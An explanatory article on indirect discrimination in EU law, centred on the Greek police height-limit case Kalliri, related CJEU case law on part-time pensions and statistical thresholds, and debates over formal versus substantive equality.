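# Indirect discrimination in EU law and the duty to accommodate protected differences

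## What does EU law mean by equal treatment and indirect discrimination?

In EU law, indirect discrimination is the use of a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Greece, for example, once set a single minimum height for police recruits that far more women than men failed to meet. EU law bans both indirect and direct discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of sex, ethnic origin, religion or another protected ground (a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination).

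Lawyers often say that the ban on indirect discrimination goes further than formal equality, the principle that people in like situations should be treated alike whatever the effect. They say it secures substantive equality, a family of views on which equality also depends on how a rule affects people and on their starting positions. On that reading, rule-makers must accommodate protected differences, such as women's lower average height or the observance of a weekly day of rest. Whether EU law imposes so wide a duty is disputed. The answer matters for dress codes, shift rosters and software that applies the same cut-off score to every job applicant.

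### Directives and the division of work between courts

Most of this law consists of directives, which are EU laws addressed to the Member States. Each state must bring its own legislation into line with a directive by a deadline. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which the Council of the European Union adopted to secure equal treatment at work, set a deadline of 2 December 2003 but allowed up to three more years for the rules on age and disability. A worker who complains of discrimination therefore usually sues under a national statute in a national court, and the judge interprets that statute in light of the directive it implements. The directives set minimum standards, so a state may protect more grounds or more areas of life, but it may not use a directive to justify lowering the protection it already gives.

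When the meaning of the EU text is unclear, Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the national court ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret it. A court of last instance must normally do so, and in *Remling* (2026) the CJEU held that such a court must give reasons whenever it declines. The CJEU's answer is called a preliminary ruling because it does not settle the dispute. According to the CJEU's glossary entry *Reference for preliminary ruling*, the national judge makes the final decision, applying EU law as the CJEU has interpreted it.

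That arrangement has a large effect on discrimination cases, where the outcome often depends on whether an employer really needed a particular rule. The CJEU sometimes decides that itself. Often it only guides the national court through the issues and leaves the assessment to that court, as the legal scholar Christa Tobler (2022) observes in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission. A claimant can therefore lose in the national court even if the CJEU has set a demanding test for the employer to meet.

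### Who has protection, and where

Most EU law on equal treatment is in four directives, which differ in scope. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on racial and ethnic origin, has the widest scope, covering employment, social security, healthcare, education, and goods and services open to the public, including housing. Directive 2000/78, which the Council adopted five months later, protects religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation. Two directives deal with sex discrimination. *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), a law of the European Parliament and the Council, covers access to work, pay, working conditions and occupational pensions. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers goods and services but excludes education and the content of media and advertising.

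| Protected ground | Employment and occupation | Social security | Education | Goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54 | Occupational schemes: Directive 2006/54; state schemes: an older directive, 79/7 | None of the four | Directive 2004/113 |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78 | None of the four | None of the four | None of the four |
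| Charter: Article 20 (everyone), Article 21 (open list of grounds), Article 23 (sex) | Within the scope of EU law | Within the scope of EU law | Within the scope of EU law | Within the scope of EU law |

The third row has awkward results. A deaf woman whom an employer's rule shuts out of a job can invoke Directive 2000/78. If a bank's rule shuts her out of a loan because she is deaf, none of the four directives helps her, though her national law may. (Vocational training counts as employment for these purposes, so the gap in education is a little narrower than the table suggests.)

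The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, in the last row, does not by itself fill the gaps. It has had the same legal rank as the treaties since December 2009. Article 20 declares everyone equal before the law, Article 21 forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those in a list that includes religion, disability, language, property and birth, and Article 23 guarantees equal treatment of women and men in all areas. But the Charter binds a Member State only when the state acts within the scope of EU law, so Article 21 cannot by itself extend protection against disability discrimination to banking. Its open list also does not add grounds to the closed lists in the directives. Iamiceli, Colombi Ciacchi and colleagues (2022), in *EU Fundamental Rights and Non-Discrimination*, a casebook for judges, point to the Court's refusal in the *FOA* case to add grounds by analogy.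 Tobler explains that, as a last resort, a claimant may rely on Article 21 even against a private employer if a national law conflicts with EU law and cannot be interpreted in a way that removes the conflict.

### The two definitions

Direct discrimination occurs where one person is treated less favourably on a protected ground than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The other person is called the comparator. The words "would be" allow a claimant to use a hypothetical comparator, which helps where nobody else holds the same job.

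Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. All four directives use nearly these words. Directive 2000/78 adds a separate exception for disability, tied to the duty in its Article 5 to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" can cover a statute, a clause in a collective agreement, an unwritten hiring habit or a pass mark, all referred to here as "neutral rules". The rule-maker's intentions are irrelevant, so a manager who never thought about women when drafting a rule can still have discriminated against them.

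Under this definition, a neutral rule that hurts a protected group is indirect discrimination only if it lacks a justification. A rule that passes the justification test is lawful and is not discrimination under the directives, even though the people it hurts are no better off. Much of the argument about whether the ban amounts to a duty to accommodate concerns how hard that test is to pass.

### A claim, step by step

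A claimant must first show that the case falls within one of the directives, or a wider national law, and identify the neutral rule. In the CJEU's *Deutsche Telekom* case, C-50/96, the rule excluded part-time workers from a supplementary pension and did not mention sex.

The next requirement is a particular disadvantage. Evidence before the German court showed that women made up 95% of Deutsche Telekom's part-time staff in 1991. Whether that figure shows a disadvantage to women depends on the makeup of the whole workforce. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 190 of its 200 part-timers are women. Excluding part-timers then denies a pension to 19% of the women and 1% of the men. Now suppose the firm employs 1,900 women and 100 men, with the same 200 part-timers. Women are still 95% of those who lose out, but the rule affects 10% of each sex, so there is no disparity.

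No directive sets a threshold for disadvantage. In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters out of ordinary reach in a mostly Roma district, the CJEU referred to a measure that disadvantages "far more persons" with the protected characteristic than without it, but declined to require any particular degree of seriousness. Statistics can help prove the disadvantage but are not required. Since the definition requires only that a rule "would put" people at a disadvantage, a likely effect is enough, and Tobler advises national courts to take this easier route where they can, relying on common knowledge or obvious facts. For example, a court could accept without a survey that women are on average shorter than men.

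A claim can still fail at this stage. For ethnic origin and religion, the Court has required that the rule burden people of a *particular* origin or faith, so a rule that burdens minorities in general may fall outside the ban. The Court has also occasionally let defendants argue that the two groups were not in comparable situations. Tobler thinks this is a mistake that could make the ban ineffective. A part-timer's situation does differ from a full-timer's, for example, and if that difference could end the case, the employer would never have to explain why working part-time should deprive anyone of a pension.

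Once the claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts. Directives 2000/43, 2000/78 and 2006/54 all contain this rule, with exceptions for criminal proceedings and for procedures in which the court itself investigates the facts. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that there was no real disadvantage or that it was unrelated to the protected ground. Otherwise, the employer must prove objective justification, which has three elements.

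The first requirement is a legitimate aim. Unlike the defences to direct discrimination, legitimate aims are not limited to a fixed list. The CJEU accepts most aims fairly readily, though in recent cases it has required employers to show a genuine need. Most defences that fail do so because of the means. The means must be appropriate, which requires that they actually serve the aim and that the employer pursues it consistently and systematically. They must also be necessary, which requires that no other measure with a smaller effect, or no effect, on the protected group would achieve the aim.

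A shop might deny part-timers a pension because it wants staff for evening shifts. If full-timers who never work evenings get the pension anyway, the exclusion is poorly suited to that aim and may not count as appropriate. If a bonus for evening work would fill the shifts just as well, the exclusion is unnecessary. Something like accommodation enters the law here, because an employer defending a rule must address the alternatives to it. But an alternative that serves the aim noticeably less well does not show that the original rule was unnecessary, even if it would be much better for the people the rule shuts out. A court could still ask whether the harm to them outweighs the benefit to the employer, which lawyers call proportionality in the narrow sense, but according to Tobler the CJEU rarely does so.

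### Why the line between direct and indirect matters

An employer accused of direct discrimination cannot use this open-ended defence and can rely only on exceptions written into the legislation, such as the one for a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", a characteristic without which a person cannot properly do the job. (Age is different because Directive 2000/78 lets states allow even openly age-based rules if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.) So a defendant usually prefers to have a rule classed as indirect discrimination, and is tempted to replace the forbidden criterion with one that sounds neutral.

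Pregnancy is the classic test of whether using a substitute for sex counts as direct discrimination. In June 1981 Ms Dekker, who was pregnant, applied to be an instructor at a Dutch youth training centre. The centre considered her the best candidate but turned her down because rules on unfitness for work treated absence for pregnancy like absence for illness, and it feared the financial consequences. Although the refusal could be described as a neutral policy against foreseeable absences, the CJEU held in *Case C-177/88 Dekker* (1990) that it was direct sex discrimination, because employers can refuse only women on grounds of pregnancy. The employer's expected loss was no defence. As the consultancy Inclusive Employers explains in *Landmark Case*, it also follows that a woman in this position need not find a non-pregnant comparator. Directive 2006/54 now expressly counts less favourable treatment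 related to pregnancy or maternity leave as discrimination.

The Court has since generalised the point in *Szpital Kliniczny*, a 2021 disability case, holding that a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected ground directly discriminates even if it is worded neutrally. Tobler reads the cases as depending on whom the criterion excludes. Sometimes everyone disadvantaged belongs to the protected group, as with pregnancy. In other cases the disadvantaged group is mixed, but some of its members could never meet the criterion. *Hay*, from 2013, concerned a French bank that reserved certain benefits for employees who married, at a time when same-sex couples in France could not. A neutral criterion can also be direct discrimination if someone proves that the rule-maker chose it for reasons related to the protected ground, one of the possibilities the Court raised in *CHEZ*.

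A rule based on height or part-time work, by contrast, has both men and women among the people it favours and the people it disadvantages, because some women are tall, some men are short, and some men work part-time. Such a rule is indirect discrimination at most, and whoever made it can try to justify it.

### Where the idea came from

The EU concept of indirect discrimination has an American precursor in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Black employees at a power plant challenged a requirement that workers have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to be hired for or transferred to certain jobs. The company had not designed either requirement to measure the ability to do a particular job. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employees. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" unless the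 employer shows business necessity. The Court added that Congress had required the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" but had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

The decisive European case was about pensions. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked for 15 years at Bilka, part of a German department-store group. Bilka refused her its occupational pension because she worked part-time and the scheme required 15 years of full-time work, according to MDWiki's *Bilka-Kaufhaus GmbH v Weber von Hartz*. She argued that this condition disadvantaged women, who worked part-time more often than men. Germany's Federal Labour Court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled in 1986 that excluding part-timers infringed the treaty's guarantee of equal pay if it affected far more women than men, unless the employer could show that factors unrelated to sex justified it.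 To be justified, the exclusion had to meet a real business need and be an appropriate and necessary way of meeting it. The directives' wording on justification comes from this test.

The German court also asked whether Bilka had to design its pension scheme to take account of the difficulty many workers with families had in qualifying. The CJEU answered that the equal pay article imposed no such obligation. An employer might have to abandon an exclusion it could not justify, but it did not have to design its pension scheme to accommodate the family duties that made full-time work hard for many women.

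## How can one height limit for everyone discriminate against women?

The Greek height limit for police recruits applied to both men and women, but it excluded most women and few men. In 2007, Maria-Eleni Kalliri applied to enter the competition for places at the police school. The notice required every candidate to be at least 1.70 m tall without shoes. She was 1.68 m tall, and her local police station returned her papers.

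Until 2003 the limit for women had been 1.65 m, so she would have been tall enough. Mulder (2021), in *Indirect Sex Discrimination in Employment*, a report for the European Commission, traces the change to an equality reform. Greece had capped women's share of police school places at 15%. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, held in 1998 that the cap was direct sex discrimination, and a 2003 statute replaced it with the same physical requirements and athletic tests for both sexes. A decree then raised the women's height limit to match the men's. Mulder thinks the height rules had much the same effect as the cap.

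Kalliri won her case in the Administrative Court of Appeal in Athens in 2008. Two ministers appealed to the Council of State, which in 2016 asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed such a limit. The CJEU answered in *Kalliri* (2017), applying Directive 76/207 because the events took place before the deadline for implementing its successor, Directive 2006/54. Both directives define indirect discrimination in the same words.

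### Why the limit put women at a disadvantage

The CJEU ruled out direct discrimination in two short paragraphs, because the law treated all candidates the same regardless of sex. Unlike pregnancy, height is also not a proxy for sex.

The CJEU then asked whether this neutrally worded law worked to the disadvantage of "far more women than men". The Council of State had found that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m, and the CJEU accepted this without citing any figures. It concluded that the law "constitutes indirect discrimination", although strictly it had found only a particular disadvantage, which the state could still justify.

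Both courts compared men and women in general. Counting rejected applicants would probably have understated the effect, because women who knew they were too short had little reason to apply.

Mitsopoulou (2021) reports in *Kalliri follow-up* that when the case returned to Greece, the Council of State looked at height data for 2001 to 2009. Men aged 18 to 24 averaged 1.77 to 1.78 m, and women of the same age averaged 1.63 m. The 1.70 m limit excluded 81% of women and about 20% of men, a rate about four times as high for women.

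These averages can also be used to estimate the effect of other limits. Heights within each sex roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the share of people who pass a limit depends on the limit, the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely heights spread around the mean. Mitsopoulou gives no standard deviations, so the table assumes 7 cm for men and 6.5 cm for women, with means of 177.5 cm and 163 cm. A limit of 1.70 m is 7 cm above the women's mean, or 7 ÷ 6.5 = 1.08 standard deviations, so about 14% of women would pass it.

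| Height limit | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's pass rate ÷ men's | Women's failure rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 m | 86% | 14% | 0.16 | 6 |
| 1.65 m | 96% | 38% | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.60 m | 99% | 68% | 0.68 | about 50 |

The Council of State's pass rates at 1.70 m, 80% for men and 19% for women, would imply standard deviations of about 9 cm and 8 cm. Those are large for adult height, so its averages and percentages may not describe quite the same people. Using these larger standard deviations makes little difference at the other limits, with 40% of women passing at 1.65 m and 65% at 1.60 m. With either set of standard deviations, the 2003 decree cut the share of young women who were tall enough by more than half.

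Even the old women's limit was far from an equal burden. At 1.65 m it excluded about 62% of women, while the men's limit of 1.70 m excluded about 14% of men. A women's limit that excluded only 14% would have to be about 1.56 m. (Whether the law allows separate limits at all is another matter.)

The last two columns of the table show that as the limit falls, women's chances of passing approach men's, but almost all the people who still fail are women. A court that compares pass rates would therefore find 1.60 m the least unequal of the three limits, while a court that compares only failure rates would find it the most unequal. According to Mulder, the CJEU has at different times looked at the people a rule benefits and at the people it harms, and national courts are unsure which to choose.

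### Why the justification looked weak

The Greek government argued that police officers need certain physical attributes to do their work and that a minimum height was an appropriate and necessary way to secure them. The CJEU accepted the operational capacity of the police as a legitimate aim, as it had in two earlier cases about age limits for Spanish police recruits. It doubted only whether a minimum height was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

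The Court first noted that some police duties, such as arresting people, guarding detainees and going on patrol, may require physical force, while others, such as helping members of the public and directing traffic, do not clearly require it. On its own, this point is open to the reply that a police force may want every recruit to be available for every duty, since an officer who directs traffic in the morning may have to make an arrest in the afternoon.

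The CJEU also said that even if every police job required physical aptitude, that aptitude did not appear to be necessarily connected with a certain height, and shorter people did not naturally lack it. This is the stronger objection, because it applies however the force organises its work. A limit of 1.70 m lets an unfit man of 1.75 m compete for a place but excludes a strong woman of 1.68 m.

Greece's own practice made the limit harder to defend. The CJEU thought it relevant that the police had accepted women of 1.65 m until 2003, and that the armed forces, port police and coast guard had a minimum of 1.60 m for women. If a woman of 1.65 m could do police work in 2002, it is hard to see why she could not do so in 2004. (The limit for men is doubtful for the same reason, since a man of 1.68 m can presumably do the job if a woman of that height can.) According to Mulder, the European Commission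 also submitted that height limits for women in other European police forces ranged from 1.52 m to 1.65 m, and that only Greece required 1.70 m.

Finally, the CJEU held that the state could "in any event" achieve its aim by means that disadvantaged women less, such as tests of candidates' physical ability. Greece could not easily argue that tests would serve the aim less well, because they directly measure the ability that height was supposed to predict. It also could not argue that tests were impractical, since the 2003 reform had already introduced athletic tests for every candidate. Adding a height limit to those tests could only exclude people who might have passed them.

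Atrey (2017), in *CJEU in Kalliri*, reads the judgment as tightening the law by demanding a closer fit between a selection criterion and its aim. The wording of the test had not changed, as *Bilka* had already required appropriate and necessary means in 1986. But the CJEU applied the test closely, and to a recruitment rule. Most of its earlier cases on indirect sex discrimination were about pay or social security.

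### How large must the gap be?

Few would dispute that a gap of 61 percentage points, as in the Greek figures, puts women at a disadvantage. The leading case on smaller gaps is *Seymour-Smith* (1999). Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in Britain in May 1991, each after about 15 months. A 1985 order required employees to have two years' service before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the relevant workforce met that requirement.

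The parties disagreed about how to judge a gap of 8.5 points. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference was enough if the statistics were reliable and covered the whole workforce over a long period. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The Commission proposed asking whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. That test does not measure how large a gap is, and in a workforce of 18.73 million people almost any difference would pass it.

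The CJEU instead told the national court to check whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition. It added that the 1985 figures did not, on their face, show this. It said a court might also find a disadvantage where the figures showed "a lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period".

The gap looks smaller when measured by who meets the condition than by who fails it. Women were 11% less likely than men to qualify for protection, but 38% more likely to lack it (31.1% against 22.6%). The English Court of Appeal had instead calculated that 370,000 fewer women had protection than one would expect if the sexes had fared equally.

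When the case went back to Britain, the judges disagreed about what the CJEU's guidance meant. The agreed figures in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000) show a gap of 7.8 to 8.8 points in every year from 1985 to 1990, then 7.1 points in 1991 and 4.3 in 1993. Lord Slynn thought this too small. He said it would be odd to find no discrimination in 1985 and then find it in 1991, when slightly more women could comply. Lord Goff agreed with Lord Nicholls that a lasting gap of this size was enough. The government still won, because the judges who found a disadvantage accepted its justification.

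Lord Slynn's objection has some force if the question is how much the rule disadvantages women in a given year. But duration matters because a one-year gap may be an accident of the labour market, whereas a gap that stays about the same size for six years probably reflects something stable about how women and men work. Neither the CJEU nor the House of Lords said how many years or percentage points would be enough in the next case.

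### Whom should a court compare?

The size of a gap also depends on which men and women a court counts. In *YS v NK* (2020), a retired Austrian man challenged laws that reduced high company pensions. His former employer, 51% owned by the province of Lower Austria, had promised to pay him a pension from its own funds. The laws required it to withhold a contribution from the part above a threshold (€5,370 a month in 2020) and barred it from raising his pension in 2018 because his total pension income exceeded €4,980 a month. He argued that the laws discriminated indirectly against men, who made up most of those affected.

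Juliane Kokott advised the CJEU on the case as an Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives a reasoned but non-binding opinion before it rules. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 7 May 2020*, Kokott (2020) objected that the number of men affected depended largely on who had held management posts in state-controlled companies until the end of the 1990s. Comparing all male pensioners with all female pensioners would not help, because many women of that generation had never been offered a company pension. The result would reflect the working conditions of the time more than the effect of the pension laws.

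Kokott's solution was to count only people who received this kind of pension from a state-controlled company. The national court should compare the percentage of men in that group whose pension was above the threshold with the percentage of women. The CJEU agreed. A legislator could still hide a disadvantage by drawing the boundaries of a law so that few women fall within it. Kokott partly guarded against this by allowing a court to doubt the figures if the mix of men and women inside those boundaries was itself anomalous.

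She also suggested, more unusually, that if the laws did affect men more, the state should face a lighter burden in justifying them. The reason for such an effect was almost certainly that men still earned more than women and held more of the senior posts. Unlike the rules in earlier cases, the laws would therefore not deepen the existing economic inequality between the sexes. On that approach, Greece would not face a lighter burden, because the height limit made it harder for women to enter an occupation that already had few women.

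The CJEU did not take up the suggestion. It applied the ordinary test, which, as stated, does not consider the direction of existing inequality, and found that the Austrian laws were probably justified. The laws aimed to secure the long-term funding of pensions and narrow the gap between large and small ones, and the deductions rose with the size of the pension. The CJEU left the final decision to the Austrian court.

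In both the British and Austrian cases, the CJEU said that Member States have a broad margin of discretion in social policy, but in *Seymour-Smith* it warned that "mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment could not justify the two-year rule. In *Kalliri* it did not mention the margin, perhaps because Greece was acting as an employer choosing its own staff. A state defending a selection rule should therefore expect closer scrutiny than one defending a pension reform.

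### Why there is no fixed threshold

*Kalliri* uses the phrase "far more women than men", which sounds like a head count, while *Seymour-Smith* and *YS v NK* require a comparison of proportions. The difference hardly matters for height, because the population has about as many women as men, but it matters a great deal in a workplace where most employees are women.

*KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024) concerned part-time carers at a German dialysis provider, who received overtime supplements only once they had worked more than a full-timer's normal hours. According to Nautech News' *Equal treatment in matters of employment and social security*, the CJEU held that the unaffected group did not have to consist mostly of men. Such a rule can affect women disproportionately even when most full-timers are women. Suppose a clinic employs 800 women and 200 men, and 400 of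 the women and 20 of the men work part-time. Women make up 400 of the 580 full-timers, but the rule affects half of the women and only a tenth of the men.

Germany's Federal Labour Court applied the judgment in December 2024. More than 90% of the part-timers were women, and the court found indirect sex discrimination. According to Global Workplace Insider's *transparency of remuneration* (2025), the claimant received the extra time credit she had asked for and €250 in compensation.

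At other times the CJEU has dispensed with figures or given them little weight. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 case about bonuses, Mulder describes how the court reasoned from women's typical family duties and career paths that criteria such as mobility and training could disadvantage them. In *Schuch-Ghannadan*, from 2019, it let a claimant who could not get her employer's figures rely on general labour-market data. But in *Jørgensen*, from 2000, it refused to treat figures on doctors as representative. The disputed rule harmed only 22 of 1,680 practitioners. Women made up 64% of those 22, against 18% of the whole group, but a percentage based on so few people can be high by chance.

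Some national courts have wanted something firmer. Mulder reports that the Netherlands uses a correlation coefficient, φ (phi), to decide whether a difference is large enough:

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + c)(b + d)(a + b)(c + d))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of women and men whom a rule disadvantages, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of women and men whom it does not. φ is 0 if the rule disadvantages the same proportion of each sex, and 1 if it disadvantages every woman and no man. For equal numbers of men and women, the Council of State's height figures give a φ of about 0.61, and the 1985 figures in *Seymour-Smith* give about 0.10. Mulder's printed cut-off of 1.5 must be a misprint, because φ cannot exceed 1. If the intended figure was 0.15, the φ for the height limit would be well above the cut-off and the φ for the British rule would be below it.

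A single cut-off would make cases easier to predict, but Dutch courts have refused to supplement the result with evidence such as long-term trends, even though such evidence is relevant under *Seymour-Smith*. Mulder doubts that EU law requires such a rigid approach. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that the lack of a threshold is deliberate, because how much disparity the law should tolerate depends on the kind of harm, the group affected and the country's history. They also acknowledge that, as a result, courts use contradictory measures and people receive uneven protection across Europe.

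The uncertainty matters little to a claimant like Kalliri, because the disadvantage is obvious. It matters more to someone who has only a few colleagues to compare, or who faces a rule whose effects are hard to guess. She cannot rely on common sense to show the disadvantage, and the employer probably holds the data.

### What Greece had to change

The CJEU ruled that Directive 76/207 did not allow a law such as the Greek one, because the limit disadvantaged far more women than men and did not appear appropriate or necessary. It left the final assessment to the Council of State. In June 2021, about 14 years after the dispute began, the full Council of State rejected the ministers' appeals in Kalliri's case and five similar ones. Mitsopoulou reports that it found nothing in the duties of police officers that required a limit 7 cm above the average woman's height. Four of the judges added that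 the limit violated meritocracy as well as sex equality, because strength, speed and endurance do not depend on a particular height.

Greece therefore had to stop using 1.70 m as a condition of entry for women. It did not have to reserve places for women or recruit a particular number of them. Kalliri had sought the chance to compete, and she could still have failed the athletic tests or the exams. The CJEU did not tell Greece what to replace the limit with. It mentioned ability tests as a less harmful method, but did not require Greece to adopt them.

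Austria required policewomen to be taller than 1.63 m and policemen taller than 1.68 m until it dropped both limits in 2012. Ireland replaced its height requirements with physical competency tests that set different minimum standards for men and women, according to Mulder. Lower Saxony, in Germany, gives applicants shorter than 1.63 m a special sports test. Abolishing a height limit does not by itself bring women into the police. At the time of *Kalliri*, Greek Reporter reported that women made up 13% of police officers in Greece; 18% in France, which had scrapped a 1.60 m rule in 2010; and 29% in England and Wales, which had abandoned height limits around 1990. These figures cannot isolate the effect of height rules, partly because Greece had also capped women's entry for years.

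A court may uphold a common height limit if the state has better evidence for it. In comments published with Mitsopoulou's report, the German lawyer Leif Born describes a 2018 judgment from North Rhine-Westphalia that upheld a limit of 1.63 m for all police applicants. The court accepted that the limit might disadvantage women, but relied on a scientific study's conclusion that only people of at least that height could be sure of managing most police duties. It saw no conflict with *Kalliri*. Based on the Greek averages, the same limit would exclude half of all young women and about 2% of young men.

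*Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017), the CJEU's press release, states that the court's interpretation of the directive binds courts in other Member States that face the same issue. Those courts still find the facts for themselves. A study of actual police tasks is better evidence than the general claims Greece made, but it does not answer the CJEU's last point, because a force could test whether an applicant of 1.60 m can do the work. If far fewer women than men can pass that test, the force will have to justify it in the same way.

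## Why is the ban on indirect discrimination called substantive equality?

The reform that set a single height limit for Greek police recruits made the law formally more equal, but it excluded many more women. If the later judgment against that limit advanced equality, then equality must mean more than identical treatment. Lawyers call this broader idea "substantive equality", but they use the term in several senses, and the ban on indirect discrimination fits some of them much better than others.

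### Treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently

European courts usually start from a formula that goes back to Aristotle: treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. *The Concepts of Equality and Non-Discrimination in Europe* (McCrudden and Prechal, 2009), a report for the European Commission, describes it as the common starting point for interpreting equality clauses in national constitutions. Treating like cases alike is formal equality. The requirement to treat unlike cases differently goes further, because a single rule for everyone can breach it.

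The CJEU applies both instructions as a general principle of EU law, which binds the EU institutions, and Member States when they act within the scope of EU law. It recognised equality as a general principle in *Ruckdeschel* (1977). In *Sermide* (1984), it stated that the principle forbids treating comparable situations differently or different situations in the same way, unless the treatment is objectively justified.

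Courts often accept such justifications readily. In *Arcelor* (2008), steelmakers complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered them but left out the chemical and non-ferrous metal industries. The CJEU found the industries comparable but upheld the scheme, because the legislature has broad discretion over complex economic choices. McCrudden and Prechal call this approach "equality as rationality", since a rational reason may be enough. Courts scrutinize a height limit that disadvantages women much more closely.

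The requirement to treat unlike cases differently also does not specify what the different treatment should be. Poland's Constitutional Court once upheld different retirement rules for women and men in mining. It reasoned that identical rules would infringe equality if biological and social differences affected how work wears people out. The ruling helped women who wanted to retire early, but a court could use similar generalisations to keep women out of mines altogether.

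### The accountant who refused to wear a uniform

The best-known application of the instruction to treat unlike cases differently is *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. That court is separate from the CJEU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which all EU Member States have ratified.

Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to wear military uniform while Greece was officially under general mobilisation. In December 1983 a military tribunal convicted him of insubordination and sentenced him to four years in prison, of which he served two years and a day. In 1988 he came second among 60 candidates in an examination for twelve posts as a chartered accountant. The profession's governing board refused to appoint him because the law excluded anyone convicted of a serious crime.

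The Greek government defended the law as neutral because it applied generally. The board could not inquire into the reasons for a criminal conviction, and an Orthodox or Catholic Christian with a serious criminal conviction would also have been excluded.

Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights, which do not include access to a profession. Thlimmenos therefore complained that the law made no distinction between people convicted because of their religious beliefs and people convicted of other offences, which brought in his freedom of religion. A complaint that the law treated convicted people worse than others would not have been enough. The judges agreed with him unanimously and held that a state also discriminates if, without an objective and reasonable justification, it fails "to treat differently persons whose situations are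 significantly different".

Greece had no such justification. Refusing to wear a uniform on religious grounds did not suggest dishonesty that would make someone a bad accountant, and Thlimmenos had already served his sentence. The court found that the violation lay in the legislation itself, because Greece had failed to introduce "appropriate exceptions" to the exclusion, which could still apply to embezzlers.

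Thlimmenos wanted an exception and did not need statistics about Jehovah's Witnesses, whereas Kalliri challenged the height limit itself. In *Emerging from the Shadows*, the legal scholar Sandra Fredman calls his case the court's first real breakthrough beyond equal treatment, but not yet a full principle of indirect discrimination. In her view, the court reached that principle in 2007 with *D.H. v Czech Republic*, a case about educational tests that sent a disproportionate number of Roma children to special schools with inferior teaching. A smaller panel of the court had found no discrimination because every pupil took the same tests, but the Grand Chamber reversed its decision.

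It was also easy to make an exception for Thlimmenos, because the reason for the rule did not apply to him. Someone with pacifist beliefs who applies for a job that requires carrying a gun would be harder to exempt, because those beliefs affect the work itself. According to Doughty Street Chambers' 2026 commentary *Delimiting Thlimmenos discrimination*, the boundaries of the principle "remain poorly articulated and understood".

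### Who decides which differences matter?

The American legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the problem lay in the formula itself, which has no content of its own. It cannot cover only people who are alike in every respect, because no two people are, and it cannot cover everyone who is alike in some respect, because then everyone would have to be treated the same. The formula must therefore refer to people who are alike in ways that matter, and only another standard can determine which ways matter. Westen argued that courts can apply that standard directly, and that talking about equality only causes confusion.

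Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982) replied that by this reasoning legal rules are empty too. A court cannot tell from the words "freedom of speech" alone whether they protect hanging a governor in effigy. It has to decide whether the act is relevantly like a speech criticising the governor, and that means treating like cases alike. Erwin Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) objected that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself. Without it, he argued, we could not know that differences in treatment matter at all.

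Both replies give reasons to keep the idea of equality, but neither establishes which similarities matter. In *Thlimmenos*, that depended on the purpose of the exclusion. If the purpose was to keep out dishonest accountants, Thlimmenos resembled a candidate with no criminal record. But if it was to punish people who had failed in their duties to the state, as the government partly argued, he resembled other convicted people. The judges chose honesty as the standard.

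The EU directives make part of this choice in advance. They list the protected grounds, so a rule's effect on women matters in law but its effect on left-handed people, for example, does not. Courts make much of the remaining choice when they examine whether a rule is justified. In *Kalliri*, for example, the CJEU treated physical ability as relevant to police work but height as a poor measure of it.

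In *Difference and Dominance* (1987), the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon objects that the standard is usually male. She argues that the law lets women seek equality either by being the same as men or by asking for special treatment because they are different, and that both routes measure women against men. Most jobs, she points out, are designed for a worker who is not the main carer for a small child. If a woman objects, the law treats her as bringing sex into a neutral arrangement, although the arrangement already reflected how men live.

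MacKinnon also notes that men differ from women as much as women differ from men. The Greek limit was about as far above the average height of young women as it was below that of young men. Calling women's height a difference that the police must accommodate treats men's height as the norm. One could equally say that the police had been accommodating men. On this view, the remedy is to ask why the job requires a certain height, rather than to make exceptions for short women.

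In a later essay, *Equality* (2020), MacKinnon argues that the rule that unlike cases should be treated differently can excuse worse treatment, as when employers pay women less because their work differs from men's. She would instead ask whether a practice keeps a historically disadvantaged group in a subordinate position.

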